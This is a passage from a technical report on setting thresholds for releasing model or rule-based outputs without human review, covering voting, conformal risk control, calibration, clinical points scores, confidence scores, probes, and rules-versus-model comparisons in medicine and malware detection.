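Repeating a consultation and taking the majority answer fixes errors that vary from run to run. If each consultation is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. One CDM patient had gallstones with an inflamed gallbladder and an ambiguous ultrasound. The agent diagnosed a milder condition in the first run and the right one in the other four. The evidence score was high (0.853) because the evidence was sufficient and the score does not depend on the diagnosis.

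If the errors are related, five runs carry less information than five independent opinions. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of voting in competition mathematics, gives the effective number of votes as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *N* is the number of runs and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, five runs count as 2.3 votes, and no number of runs counts as more than 3.3.

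In the liver cohort without imaging reports, repeated runs gave the same wrong diagnosis because every run lacked the same information. Of the 225 VivaBench cases with five complete runs, the agent got 31 wrong every time, but in 23 of those it gave five different wrong answers. One patient had tuberculosis of the nervous system. Three runs found a positive test for it and still diagnosed something else, and the other two never ordered the test. Checking for disagreement between runs can flag a case like this for review, but it misses cases where every run makes the same mistake.

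Larger models don't remove this problem. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 extra answers to each question from models of different sizes. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, but errors repeated every time did not. A detector based on disagreement between samples ranked right answers above varying errors 88% of the time in one test, but above repeated errors only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Reasoning before answering has a mixed effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match, typically by 13 percentage points, but far fewer problems drew mostly wrong answers.

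A second model is a better check on repeated errors than more runs of the first. Tan and colleagues found that when one model repeated an error on a question, a larger model from another family repeated the same error on only 9.6% of those questions. An error detector that also used signals from a second model did better on these errors in every comparison. Labelled cases are still the surest protection, because they reveal a repeated error however confident the model is. On the liver cases with missing information, agreement between runs could not stop the release, but the check against known diagnoses did.

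### The least that people must review

Some targets are out of reach at a given review load whatever the score. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a minimum for caps on the error rate among released outputs. Let *μ* be the error rate of all outputs, *α* the cap and *p* the share released. The errors among released outputs make up at most *α* × *p* of all outputs. The errors among reviewed outputs make up at most 1 − *p*, which would mean that every reviewed output was wrong. So *μ* ≤ *α* × *p* + (1 − *p*), and therefore:

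review load ≥ (*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

On VivaBench the agent was wrong 51.8% of the time, so a 5% cap requires reviewing at least 49.3% of cases, even if the score ranks every correct diagnosis above every wrong one. Qiu and colleagues' rule releases half the cases, which left almost no room for mistakes. In a labelled sample of 150, about 72 diagnoses would be right. A perfect score would release those and three wrong ones, giving a Wilson lower bound of about 90% on accuracy among released cases. No improvement to the score could therefore have reliably passed the 95% check with half the cases released.

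Kotte tested how often a threshold exists in practice, with six open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, eight data sets and up to six scores. The tasks were finding names in text, answering questions, classification and filling in structured records. Combined with caps of 5% to 20%, they gave 716 configurations. Three statistical tests each looked for a threshold at 90% confidence:

- Hoeffding's bound, which assumes only that each loss is between 0 and 1, found one in 51 configurations.
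- Bernstein's bound, which also uses how much the losses vary, found one in 72.
- A betting test found one in 80, or 11%.

The betting test follows an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, one released output at a time, that the error rate is below the cap. If the true error rate is at or above the cap, the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten dollars. Reaching ten dollars is therefore evidence that the threshold keeps the error rate below the cap.

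The thresholds held up well. Over five different splits of the data, only 1 of 409 that passed the betting test exceeded its cap on the test data. But most of the passes came where the model was rarely wrong, chiefly in filling in records. Of the 628 configurations with more variable losses, only eight passed. The minimum review load at a 10% cap shows how far the other tasks were from the target:

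| Task | Error rate, 3-billion model | Minimum review load | Error rate, 72-billion model | Minimum review load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news articles | 42% | 35.6% | 24% | 15.6% |
| Trivia questions | 55% | 50.0% | 27% | 18.9% |
| Real search queries | 84% | 82.2% | 70% | 66.7% |
| Humanities exam questions | 35% | 27.8% | 17% | 7.8% |

These models date from 2024, and current ones make fewer errors, so the figures will go out of date before the formula does. Kotte attributes the failures mainly to the error rates, but weak scores also contribute. On the humanities questions, the formula would let the largest model release up to 92% of its answers. But the two scores available for that model ranked right answers above wrong ones only 53% and 54% of the time on average across the models, which is too close to chance (50%) to identify a group of answers that is safe to release.

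When flaws are rare, the minimum share of answers that must be reviewed to meet a cap on the miss rate is much lower. To meet its 5% cap, the company has to review at least 190 of its 200 flawed answers, which is only 1.9% of all answers, so the obstacle is its score rather than the base rate of flaws.

Kotte also proves that no method can guarantee the cap under arbitrary distribution shift if it releases any outputs and gets correctness feedback only on those. The outputs can change just before the next release, and the system gets no warning of the error until after releasing it. In 14 of 16 tests that moved a threshold from one data set to another, the error rate among released outputs exceeded the cap. Continually adjusting the threshold didn't reduce that number. A monitor that got correctness feedback on every output, including the withheld ones, never exceeded the cap.

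### When reviewers can't take everything

Full deferral would overload the company's reviewers, who can read 4,000 answers a week but would receive 10,000. Qiu and colleagues count only computing, so they don't include this extra work when they assess full deferral.

If staff cope with full deferral by reading faster, more flawed answers can reach customers than under the rule it replaced. With a threshold of 30 and a reviewer catch rate of 80%, staff stop 152 of the 190 flawed answers in the review tier, and 48 reach customers, including the ten that were never sent to review. Under full deferral, staff have two and a half times as much to read, and if their catch rate falls below 76%, more flawed answers reach customers than before.

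Full deferral is therefore safe only if the company holds each answer until a reviewer has read it. The company would then send out about 4,000 answers a week, and its managers would look for a way to send more.

If the cap limits the share of errors among released cases, a better model can help. On VivaBench, replacing the agent's 4-billion-parameter model with one of 27 billion raised the share of correct diagnoses among released cases from 55% to 81%, and a large cloud model raised it to 86%, though both were still below 90%. With a miss-rate cap, fewer errors are not enough, and the company needs a better score. Using a larger model only to compute the score did not clearly improve the ranking on VivaBench.

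The company could also narrow the scope, for example by releasing only answers about delivery times. The scope has to be defined by something known before release. In CDM the agent was right in 96% of appendicitis cases and 70% to 73% of cases of the other three conditions, but a hospital can't limit release to patients with appendicitis, because it doesn't yet know who has it. It could limit release to patients whose records include a radiologist's conclusion. A narrower scope needs its own labelled sample.

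Finally, the company can openly loosen the cap. Lowering the required confidence has the same effect but is less visible. When Qiu and colleagues lowered it from 95% to about 84% on the liver records without radiologists' conclusions, the rule passed its check in 22.5% of splits, then missed the 95% target on the test set in all of those splits. A new cap also needs a new sample, since *READY or Not* requires fresh cases after any change made in response to a failed test.

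Full deferral can supply those cases. If staff review 4,000 answers a week, chosen at random from the 10,000, they will find about 80 flawed ones. In three weeks they will have found about 240, more than the 200 the company started with. The sample has to be random so that it includes low-scoring answers too.

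## Calibration of written rules and learned scores

A company that caps its miss rate and finds no workable threshold needs a better score. A score's ranking and calibration can improve separately. A score ranks well if flawed outputs tend to get higher values than sound ones, and it is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often outputs turn out to be flawed.

Researchers usually measure ranking by the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen flawed output scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. To measure calibration, they group outputs with similar stated risks and compare each group's average stated risk with its share of flawed outputs. The average gap across groups is the calibration error.

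### What recalibration changes

A score can be calibrated without ranking answers usefully, and vice versa. Because 2% of the company's answers are flawed, a score that gave every answer a 2% risk would be perfectly calibrated, but it would give no reason to review one answer before another. The company's actual score ranks answers usefully, but the risk of an answer scored 30 is far from 30%.

Suppose the company uses its labelled week to translate scores into observed risks. Five answers then look like this:

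| Answer | Score | Recalibrated risk | Threshold of 30 on the score | Threshold of 0.5% on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 8% | review | review |
| B | 45 | 1.3% | review | review |
| C | 30 | 0.5% | review | review |
| D | 25 | 0.4% | release | release |
| E | 10 | 0.06% | release | release |

The translation is monotone: a higher score always gets a higher risk, so the answers stay in the same order. The two thresholds therefore send the same answers to staff, and over all 10,000 answers the miss rate stays at 5% and the review load at 40%. If C is sound and D is flawed, no monotone recalibration can produce a threshold that releases C and reviews D. A recalibration that gives neighbouring scores the same risk leaves fewer thresholds to choose from, because answers that used to have different scores are now tied.

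Recalibration matters when a decision or estimate depends on the actual risk values. The company's break-even risk is 0.5%. On the original scale, reviewing every answer above 0.5% would send almost all of them to staff, while on the recalibrated scale the same rule corresponds to the threshold of 30. Muric and Minton's estimate of expected misses also needs accurate risks, because it adds up the risks of all released outputs. A miss-rate cap set from a labelled sample does not need accurate risks, because the method only counts how many flawed answers fall below each threshold.

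The AUC is also an imperfect measure of how well a score works under a capped miss rate. It averages over all thresholds, while the threshold for a 5% cap depends on the few flawed answers with the lowest scores. Two scores with the same AUC can therefore need very different numbers of reviews to meet the cap.

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) shows that combining language models' scores can worsen calibration much more than ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and gave each paragraph of facts a probability that the Court had found a violation. Saka then used formulas for weighing evidence, including Bayes' rule, to combine the paragraph scores. With Opus, the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.82, while the calibration error rose from 0.16 to 0.46. With GPT-5.5, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.78, and the calibration error again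 reached 0.46.

The calibration error came from a mismatched base rate. Bayes' rule started from a 90% chance of a violation, the share in the training data, but only half of the 200 test cases had one. A paragraph therefore counted as evidence for a violation only if it scored above 0.898. In one case where the Court had found a violation, the nine paragraphs scored between 0.56 and 0.97, with an average of 0.79. The five below 0.898 counted as evidence against a violation, and the combined probability of one came out at 12%. Recalibrating with a single parameter removed nearly all of the calibration error, but Saka's check may overstate the improvement because it appears to use the same cases for fitting and testing.

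### How a points score is built

Many written rules are points scores. Someone goes through a short list of items, gives each a few points and adds them up. Medicine has a standard recipe for building one. *Development and Internal Validation of the Soluble ST2, Age, and Estimated Glomerular* follows it for patients with heart failure:

1. Fit a regression model, which gives each item a weight.
2. Choose a convenient unit for each item, such as five years of age above 60.
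3. Divide every weight by the smallest one and round to a whole number. Here age and kidney function got 1 point per unit, and a blood marker of heart strain got 2.
4. Add up the points, and fit a second model that turns each total into a risk.

Simplifying the model in this way makes it slightly less accurate. In *Development and temporal validation of a clinical prediction score*, converting a model of blood clot risk after hip surgery to whole-number points lowered its AUC from 0.83 to 0.81. Basta Nikolić, Vasin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Temporal Evaluation of a Tiered Clinical–Ultrasound Prediction Model*, found a larger loss in a score for women with acute pelvic pain. Their full model had an AUC of 0.845 on later patients. Replacing measurements with yes-or-no items, such as "aged 50 or over", lowered it to 0.788, and rounding the weights lowered it further to 0.785.

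The bigger problem for a capped rule is that a points score has few thresholds. Basta Nikolić and colleagues wanted the highest threshold that would catch at least 95% of urgent cases in their development data, which caps the miss rate at 5%. Totals ran from −1 to 22, and only a threshold of −1 met the cap. Among 1,440 later visits, the rule released the 42 (2.9%) with that total and sent the rest on for further assessment. It missed one of 259 urgent cases, or 0.4%. The miss rate was far below the cap because the next threshold, 0, would have exceeded the cap in the development data.

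The points were also unstable. When the researchers rebuilt the score on 800 random resamples of their patients, they got 798 different sets of points. A hospital that adopts such a score should treat its points as one of many plausible sets.

### The HEART score and the 2% limit

The HEART score was built without regression. Its items came from expert opinion, according to *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain*. *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* adds that its designers wanted a score doctors could remember and work out without a calculator. The letters stand for history, ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood.

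| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | slightly suspicious | moderately suspicious | highly suspicious |
| ECG | normal | unspecific changes | significant shift of the ST segment |
| Age | under 45 | 45 to 65 | over 65 |
| Risk factors | none | one or two | three or more, or known artery disease |
| Troponin | normal | up to 3 times the normal limit | more than 3 times the limit |

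Doctors usually treat a total of 0 to 3 as low-risk. Dobies (2026), in *Exponential Modeling and Confidence Interval Analysis Reveal Limited Precision*, collected the share of patients at each total who had a major cardiac event within 30 days, using the early HEART studies:

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an event | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 4.5% | 8.0% |
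| Lower end of the 95% interval | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 0.3% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 7.2% | 12.0% |

A hospital that will not release anyone with a risk above 2% would need a threshold between 2 and 3, but totals are whole numbers. If the limit applies to the average risk of everyone released, the usual threshold can meet it. In the Dutch validation at ten hospitals, 1.7% of patients with totals of 0 to 3 had an event, though patients with a total of 3 may have a risk above the limit. Dobies concludes from the overlapping intervals that totals of 1 to 3 are statistically indistinguishable, but these studies had too few patients to separate them, and the risks may still differ.

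Janese, Byun-Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Elevated Major Adverse Cardiac Event (MACE) Risk With a HEART Score*, reviewed 1,284 visits for chest pain at a hospital in Louisiana. Of 478 patients with a score of 3 or less, 21 (4.4%) had an event within 90 days, more than twice the 2% limit. The paper's conclusion gives 4.4% as the rate at a score of 3, but the 478 include patients with scores of 0 to 2, none of whom had an event, so the rate at exactly 3 must be higher. Among these patients, a threshold of 3 broke the limit and a threshold of 2 gave no events, with no option in between. The longer follow-up and a definition of events that included strokes and hospital stays for heart failure probably raised the 4.4% figure.

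The HEART results vary a great deal between settings:

| Setting | Patients with totals of 0 to 3 | Events among them | False omission rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana hospital, 90 days | 478 | 21 | 4.4% | 27% |
| Dutch ambulances, 30 days | 86 | 4 | 4.7% | about 8% |
| Istanbul hospital, 30 days | 574 | 13 | 2.3% | 4.3% |

One reason is that the points depend on who assigns them. In the ambulance study, *Performance of the HEART Score in pre-hospital settings* (Azzahhafi, Chan Pin Yin and colleagues, 2026), ambulance staff scored 331 patients, and hospital doctors who didn't know the result scored them again. The ambulance staff put 86 patients in the low-risk group, and four of them were having a heart attack. The hospital doctors put 121 in the low-risk group, and only two (1.7%) had an event. The doctors also had a more sensitive troponin test, which accounts for some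 of the improvement. Agreement between the two sets of totals was 0.65, where 1 is perfect, and it was lowest for history and the ECG. Among the ambulance staff's 86 low-risk patients, agreement was only 0.16, but their totals were so similar that there was little variation for the two scorers to agree on.

The Istanbul figures come from *Time-stratified HEART score discrimination and calibration in emergency chest pain* (Eke Kurt, Durmuş and colleagues, 2026) and cover 2,133 patients who arrived in the evening, at night, at weekends or on public holidays. The usual threshold missed 4.3% of the 305 patients with events (confidence interval 2.5% to 7.2%), so the study can't confirm that the miss rate stays within a 5% cap. The AUC was 0.83, the same as in the Dutch validation. The stated risks, which came from the Dutch patients, were too high: they predicted about 376 events, and 305 occurred.

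The score's overall overstatement of risk came from patients whom the rule keeps for review. In the high-risk group the stated risk was 65% and 50% had events, and in the middle group the figures were 12% and 10%. In the low-risk group, the only one that a triage rule releases, the stated risk was 1.7% and 2.3% had events. With 13 events, chance could explain the difference. A triage rule still needs a calibration check on the low-risk group, because a score can overstate risk on average and understate it there.

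Eke Kurt and colleagues argue that only ranking matters when doctors apply a fixed threshold, and that miscalibration matters only when they act on the stated probability. This is correct for choosing among thresholds at one hospital. But hospitals accept a total of 3 as the threshold because published studies found few events at or below it. A hospital that adopts this threshold assumes that its own patients have similar event rates, and it has to count its own misses to find out whether they do.

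A rule could come closer to its miss-rate limit by splitting the tied group. Franc and colleagues' optimal rule decides at random among cases with equal risk, so a hospital could release everyone scoring up to 2 and a random share of those scoring 3. Random selection may be acceptable for routine AI answers, but it would be hard to explain to a patient. Splitting the group by a finer measurement, such as the troponin value itself, would be easier to defend and could improve the ranking.

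### Token probability and stated confidence

Learned scores often offer far more thresholds than a checklist, but this depends on how the system gets the number out of the model.

A language model writes text in small pieces, or tokens, and calculates a probability for each. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) combines these probabilities into a single score by taking their geometric mean. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a score of 0.71. Their product is 0.36, and it would keep falling as answers got longer. The score must be calculated from the answer the model gave, not from a reference answer. In a related method, P(True), the model is shown its own answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer is true. The score is the probability the model gives to the token "True".

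Token probabilities rarely tie, but they can bunch together. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured a model's confidence as the average token probability over its whole chain of reasoning. Half of the scores were above 0.86. They attribute this to the later parts of a long text being easy to predict, which outweighs any earlier uncertainty in the average. Such bunching is a problem when right and wrong answers are mixed together within the narrow range. Otherwise, a monotone recalibration can spread the scores out.

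Stated confidence is simpler to obtain, since the system just asks the model for a number, and it works with models whose token probabilities are hidden. Its main weakness is that many answers get the same score. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a confidence from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and the three most common values covered 78% to 92% of answers. Gemini gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. A company that released only those answers would have a 21% error rate among them and could not set a stricter threshold. The clinical agent in Qiu and colleagues' study had the same problem with written probabilities.

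Asking models to rate their confidence from 0 to 20 made the ratings somewhat more informative than a scale of 0 to 100 did, by Dai and Wang's measure. But the smaller scale has only 21 values, so it can't solve the shortage of thresholds.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) measures how many more answers must be rejected because of a plateau in confidence scores. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, judged whether film reviews were positive, and its stated confidence took just eight values. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of its answers left 97.9% of the rest correct. The next available threshold reached 98% but rejected 39.7%. An organisation with a 98% target would have to send an extra sixth of all answers to human review to gain less than one percentage point of accuracy.

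Their repair uses the token probabilities behind the stated number. Instead of taking "95" at face value, it calculates

confidence = 10 × Σ *d* × *P*(tens digit is *d*) + Σ *d* × *P*(units digit is *d*)

where *d* runs from 0 to 9. If the model gave the tens digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the units digit an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0, the confidence would be 87 + 4 = 91. On the film reviews this produced 630 different values, and rejecting 28.1% was enough to reach 98%. Over four data sets, however, the AUC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and the calibration error stayed at about 0.23. The method supplies the missing thresholds but adds little information about which answers are wrong.

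Published comparisons of scores can hide plateaus. Researchers often plot accuracy against the share of answers rejected, and many join the points with straight lines, which credits a score with results at thresholds that don't exist. When Merdjanovska and colleagues used steps instead, agreement across four runs fell from first to last among five methods.

The guarantees of the previous methods still hold when scores are coarse. Wang and colleagues used Learn then Test to decide when a model could stop reasoning about a mathematics problem early, and they met the accuracy target with every score. But accuracy stayed flat and then jumped as the target rose when they used the model's stated confidence, while it followed the target closely, with more computing saved, when they used a score read from the model's internal activity.

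Token probability doesn't always rank outputs better than stated confidence. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) checked individual claims in long texts by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Stated confidence identified the unreliable claims better than P(True) or any of the token-probability scores. An organisation should therefore compare the candidate scores on its own labelled outputs.

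### Confident errors and probes

A third kind of score comes from repeating a task and counting how often the answers agree, but it misses errors that every run repeats. Wang (2026, not the Wang of the reasoning study) measured how common these errors are in financial work in *Confidently Wrong*. Three open-weight models answered about 6,100 questions on company filings that each required finding one or more figures and calculating another. The models then answered the questions eight more times, except that Wang reran only a sample of those they had got right and weighted the results to account for this. When all eight runs agreed, the answer was wrong 15% to 23% of the time.

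Even the strictest threshold releases unanimous answers, so the miss rate cannot fall below the share of wrong answers that are unanimous. That share is 62% for Qwen3-8B, 44% for Gemma-2-9B and 13% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Wang's alternative was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Each layer of a model passes on a long list of numbers for every token. Wang took these numbers from two thirds of the way through the network, averaged them over the answer, and fitted a logistic regression on answers with known results to predict whether an answer was right. No document had questions in both the training and test data.

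Wang then sent the riskiest 20% of answers to an imagined reviewer. The table gives the share of all wrong answers that fell in that 20%. "Combined signals" is a classifier that combines P(True) with three token-probability scores, and the last column gives the highest share possible with a perfect score.

| Model | Wrong answers | P(True) | Combined signals | Probe | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
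| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 37% | 38% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 32% | 38% | 44% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 50% |

The probe caught more errors than the output signals for two of the three models and matched them for the third. Its advantage was largest among the unanimous answers, where its AUC was 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the best single output signal. It was particularly good at detecting answers that used the right figures in the wrong calculation. But it left at least 55% of the wrong answers unreviewed, far above any cap discussed so far.

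When Wang trained a probe on the filings and tested it on a second set of financial questions, or the reverse, the AUC dropped by 0.07 to 0.16, and the probe usually did worse than output signals did on the test set. Part of a probe's success may also be unrelated to what the model knows. A probe on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights still reached an AUC of 0.63 from surface features of the text, so a probe should be judged against about 0.63 instead of 0.5. Probes also need access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models for outside users, and Wang tested them only on small models.

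The probe's predicted risks also need recalibration. Wang gave right and wrong answers equal total weight in training, so the probe behaves as if half of all answers were wrong. For Qwen3-8B, which gets 30% of answers wrong, a predicted risk of 50% should correspond to a real risk of about 30%. The correction is monotone, so it doesn't change the ranking or the review results.

### Checks before setting a threshold

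For any score, if the share of all flawed outputs that receive its safest value exceeds the cap on the miss rate, the organisation needs another score.

The other checks depend on the kind of score:

| Score | What to check |
|---|---|
| Points score | Misses and review load at each total, counted locally; whether two people give the same output the same total |
| Token probability | Whether it belongs to the answer that goes out; whether flawed outputs bunch among the most confident |
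| Stated confidence | How many distinct values occur; how often the highest value is wrong |
| Agreement between runs | The share of unanimous answers that are wrong |
| Probe | Its ranking on new outputs from the same task, compared with a probe on an untrained model |

An organisation that only caps its miss rate doesn't need to check calibration. One that uses a break-even risk, or adds up risks to predict misses, does, especially among the outputs it plans to release. If the stated risks are inaccurate, it can fit a strictly monotone recalibration to the same labelled sample that sets the threshold, because this doesn't change the order of the outputs or the number of misses at any threshold. Training a probe or choosing the best of several scores changes the order, so these steps need separate labelled outputs.

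## Written rules and learned models on the same cases

An organisation choosing between a written rule and a learned score can run both on the same outputs and compare misses and review loads. Studies that have done this disagree about which is better, and the result often depends largely on how the researchers set up the comparison.

### Blood counts

Hospital laboratories release many test results without a person checking them, which is called autoverification. For a blood count, an analyser counts the cells, sorts the white cells into types and flags anything that looks abnormal. In *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026) compared the written rules of a hospital in southern Thailand with three learned models, using 63,201 blood counts from 2024. They labelled a result as flawed if the sample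 had immature or atypical white cells or clumped platelets, or if the analyser's white-cell breakdown was too far from a manual count. About 31% of the results were flawed.

They trained the models on 80% of the results and tested every method on the other 12,641. The hospital's rules had a sensitivity of 88.95% (the share of flawed results sent to review) and a specificity of 45.54% (the share of sound results released). The best model was XGBoost, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. With its threshold set for 95% sensitivity, it reached 95.04% and 81.46%. The published percentages give these counts:

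| Method | Misses (of 3,908 flawed) | Miss rate | Sound results sent to review | Review load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's rules | 432 | 11.1% | 4,756 | 65% |
| XGBoost, 95% target | 194 | 5.0% | 1,619 | 42% |
| XGBoost, 97.5% target | 97 | 2.5% | 2,712 | 52% |
| Single decision tree, 95% target | 179 | 4.6% | 2,324 | 48% |
| Single decision tree, 97.5% target | 72 | 1.8% | 5,237 | 72% |

Like a points score, the single tree had few thresholds. None was close to the 97.5% target, and the review load jumped from 48% to 72%.

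### Whether the blood-count contest was fair

Comparing two methods at different thresholds can be meaningless. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) criticises a case study on finding relevant documents for lawsuits. A generative AI tool found 87.7% of the relevant documents, but only 28.6% of its picks were relevant. An established process combining a learned model with human reviewers found 64.4%, and 39.2% of its picks were relevant. Each method did better on one measure, so these figures don't show which was better overall. The difference nearly disappeared once both methods handled the human reviewers' decisions the same way.

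This objection mostly doesn't apply to the blood-count study, because XGBoost missed fewer flawed results than the rules and sent fewer results to review. Nobody had tuned the rules to a 5% cap, but tightening all their limits to catch more flawed results would have raised their review load, which was already 65%. To improve the rules on both measures, someone would have had to tighten some limits and loosen others, using the same labelled results that trained the models.

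One limit may explain much of the gap. The hospital's rules send a result to review if the haematocrit, the share of the blood that consists of red cells, is below 36%. The study counts white-cell and platelet problems as flaws, but not red-cell problems. Sound results had an average haematocrit of 36.97% with a standard deviation of 5.87, so if the values follow a bell curve, about 43% of sound results fall below the limit. The rules sent 54% of sound results to review. If the comparison applied all the hospital's rules, as the description suggests, this limit could account for most of their unnecessary reviews.

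The models also had more information than the rules. XGBoost received measurements that the analyser doesn't report to doctors, the patient's age, and whether the sample came from a ward. Wards supplied 52% of the flawed results and 18% of the sound ones. But XGBoost's three most influential inputs were the analyser's own flags for abnormal white cells, immature cells and suspect white cells. The hospital's rules use the analyser's warnings too, so part of the model's gain comes from weighing existing warnings better.

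The choice of threshold matters less. The researchers probably set XGBoost's thresholds on the test results themselves, since they describe no separate sample for this and its sensitivity came within 0.04 percentage points of both targets, when chance alone would typically move it by about 0.3. With 3,908 flawed results, reusing the test results has a small effect. The order-statistic method would still allow about 170 misses at 95% confidence, compared with the model's 194.

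The study is therefore good evidence that a trained model can beat rules nobody has tuned to the same labels, but it provides little evidence about how the model would compare with tuned rules. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol themselves call the benefit "moderate".

### Readings from patients at home

Written rules can do better under a different measure of success. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that sorts blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings that patients send from home. The agent can look up each patient's records before it decides. Three clinicians graded each of 500 readings, and a majority agreed on 467, of which 104 needed action within a day.

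The researchers compared the agent with two sets of rules. One used fixed limits from clinical guidelines and rules of thumb, and the other checked each reading against the patient's own range over the previous 30 days.

| Method | Misses (of 104) | Miss rate | Review load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 12 | 11.5% | 31% |
| Fixed limits | 2 | 1.9% | 54% |
| Patient's own range | 85 | 81.7% | 9% |

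Kim and colleagues conclude that the agent struck the best balance. But only the fixed limits meet a 5% cap on the miss rate, and they don't meet it with 95% confidence, which would allow at most one miss among 104. The agent also had a "monitor" category for readings that could wait up to two weeks. Sending those to staff too would catch more of the 104 but raise the agent's review load to 51%, close to that of the fixed limits.

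The labels are also uncertain. All three clinicians agreed on only 43% of readings. Two doctors re-examined the 17 readings the agent had rated much more serious than the majority had, and after discussion judged none a clear over-reaction. There was no similar review of the agent's 12 misses. The company that built the agent ran the study.

### Malware and a gate that released everything

*EGAMA-RC* (Nti, 2026) compared ways of deciding when to trust a model that classifies software as harmless or malicious. Here, an output is the model's verdict, and a miss is a wrong verdict that no analyst checks. The tests covered 152,000 verdicts across three data sets and five random splits.

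The "rules only" gate releases a verdict if the model's confidence is at least 90% and the verdict passes four other checks. When there are only two possible answers, any verdict with at least 90% confidence automatically passes two of these checks, on the margin between the two answers and on the spread of the probabilities. The other two compare the verdicts and probabilities of several models. The gate is therefore mostly a round-number threshold on a learned score, so the study doesn't compare rules with models as the blood-count study does.

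The conformal gate takes its threshold from labelled cases. The combined gate releases a verdict only if both of the others would. These are the results, with approximate numbers of misses:

| Gate | Review load | Misses | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 6.38% | 195 | 0.137% |
| Conformal only | 3.69% | 937 | 0.640% |
| Both | 6.88% | 192 | 0.136% |

Adding the conformal gate to the rules required 773 more reviews and stopped at most four more wrong verdicts. On its own, the gate released 937 wrong verdicts, nearly five times as many as the rules did. About 836 of them came from one data set, BCCC, where the gate released every verdict and 11.58% were wrong.

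The cause lies in how the gate sets its threshold:

1. For each labelled case, take 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
2. Find the value that 95% of the labelled cases do not exceed. This is the cut-off.
3. For a new case, take 1 minus the probability of the model's own answer, and release the verdict if the result is at or below the cut-off.

With two possible answers, the model's own answer always has a probability of at least 50%, so the number in step 3 is never above 0.5. Every wrong verdict in the labelled sample gives a number of 0.5 or more in step 1. If the model is wrong more than 5% of the time, which is the error rate the gate was supposed to tolerate, the cut-off is therefore at least 0.5 and the gate releases everything.

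The standard conformal method instead guarantees that a set of possible answers contains the correct one 95% of the time. For a doubtful case the set contains both answers, which would be a reason to send the case to review. Unlike Learn then Test, neither version caps the errors among released verdicts. A gate that just checked the error rate on labelled BCCC cases would have shown that 11.58% was too high.

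BCCC has 8,498 malicious samples and 1,125 harmless ones, so a model that called everything malicious would be wrong 11.7% of the time, almost exactly the error rate among the verdicts the conformal gate released. The combined gate released 60% of the BCCC verdicts. Of those, 2.79% were wrong, and none labeled malware as harmless. The improvement must come from the 90% confidence rule, because the conformal gate released every verdict.

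### Chest x-rays with a fixed or a flexible order of checks

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AT-CXR*, come closest to a like-for-like comparison. Their system looks for pulmonary edema, or fluid in the lungs, on x-rays. A classifier first estimates the probability of edema, and a second measure checks how unusual the image is. The system can release a confident result on a normal-looking image at once. For any other image it has three further checks:

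- **Altered copies:** run the classifier on slightly rotated, flipped or re-contrasted copies, and release the result if the answers are stable and confident.
- **Committee:** ask four classifiers, and release the result if at least three agree.
- **Vision-language model:** ask a larger model for a suggested label, then send the case to a person.

One version of the system always runs these checks in that order. In the other, GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI, decides which to run next. Both versions use the same inputs, checks and thresholds, and both have to obey the rule against releasing doubtful cases at once. The researchers tested them on 1,000 x-rays, half with edema, in five parts:

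| | Fixed order | Language model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.8% ± 3.9 | 95.3% ± 3.3 |
| Sensitivity to edema | 92.9% ± 3.6 | 93.8% ± 2.8 |
| Error among the most confident 80% | 1.5% ± 1.7 | 1.4% ± 1.7 |
| Time per image | 1.5 seconds | 3.3 seconds |

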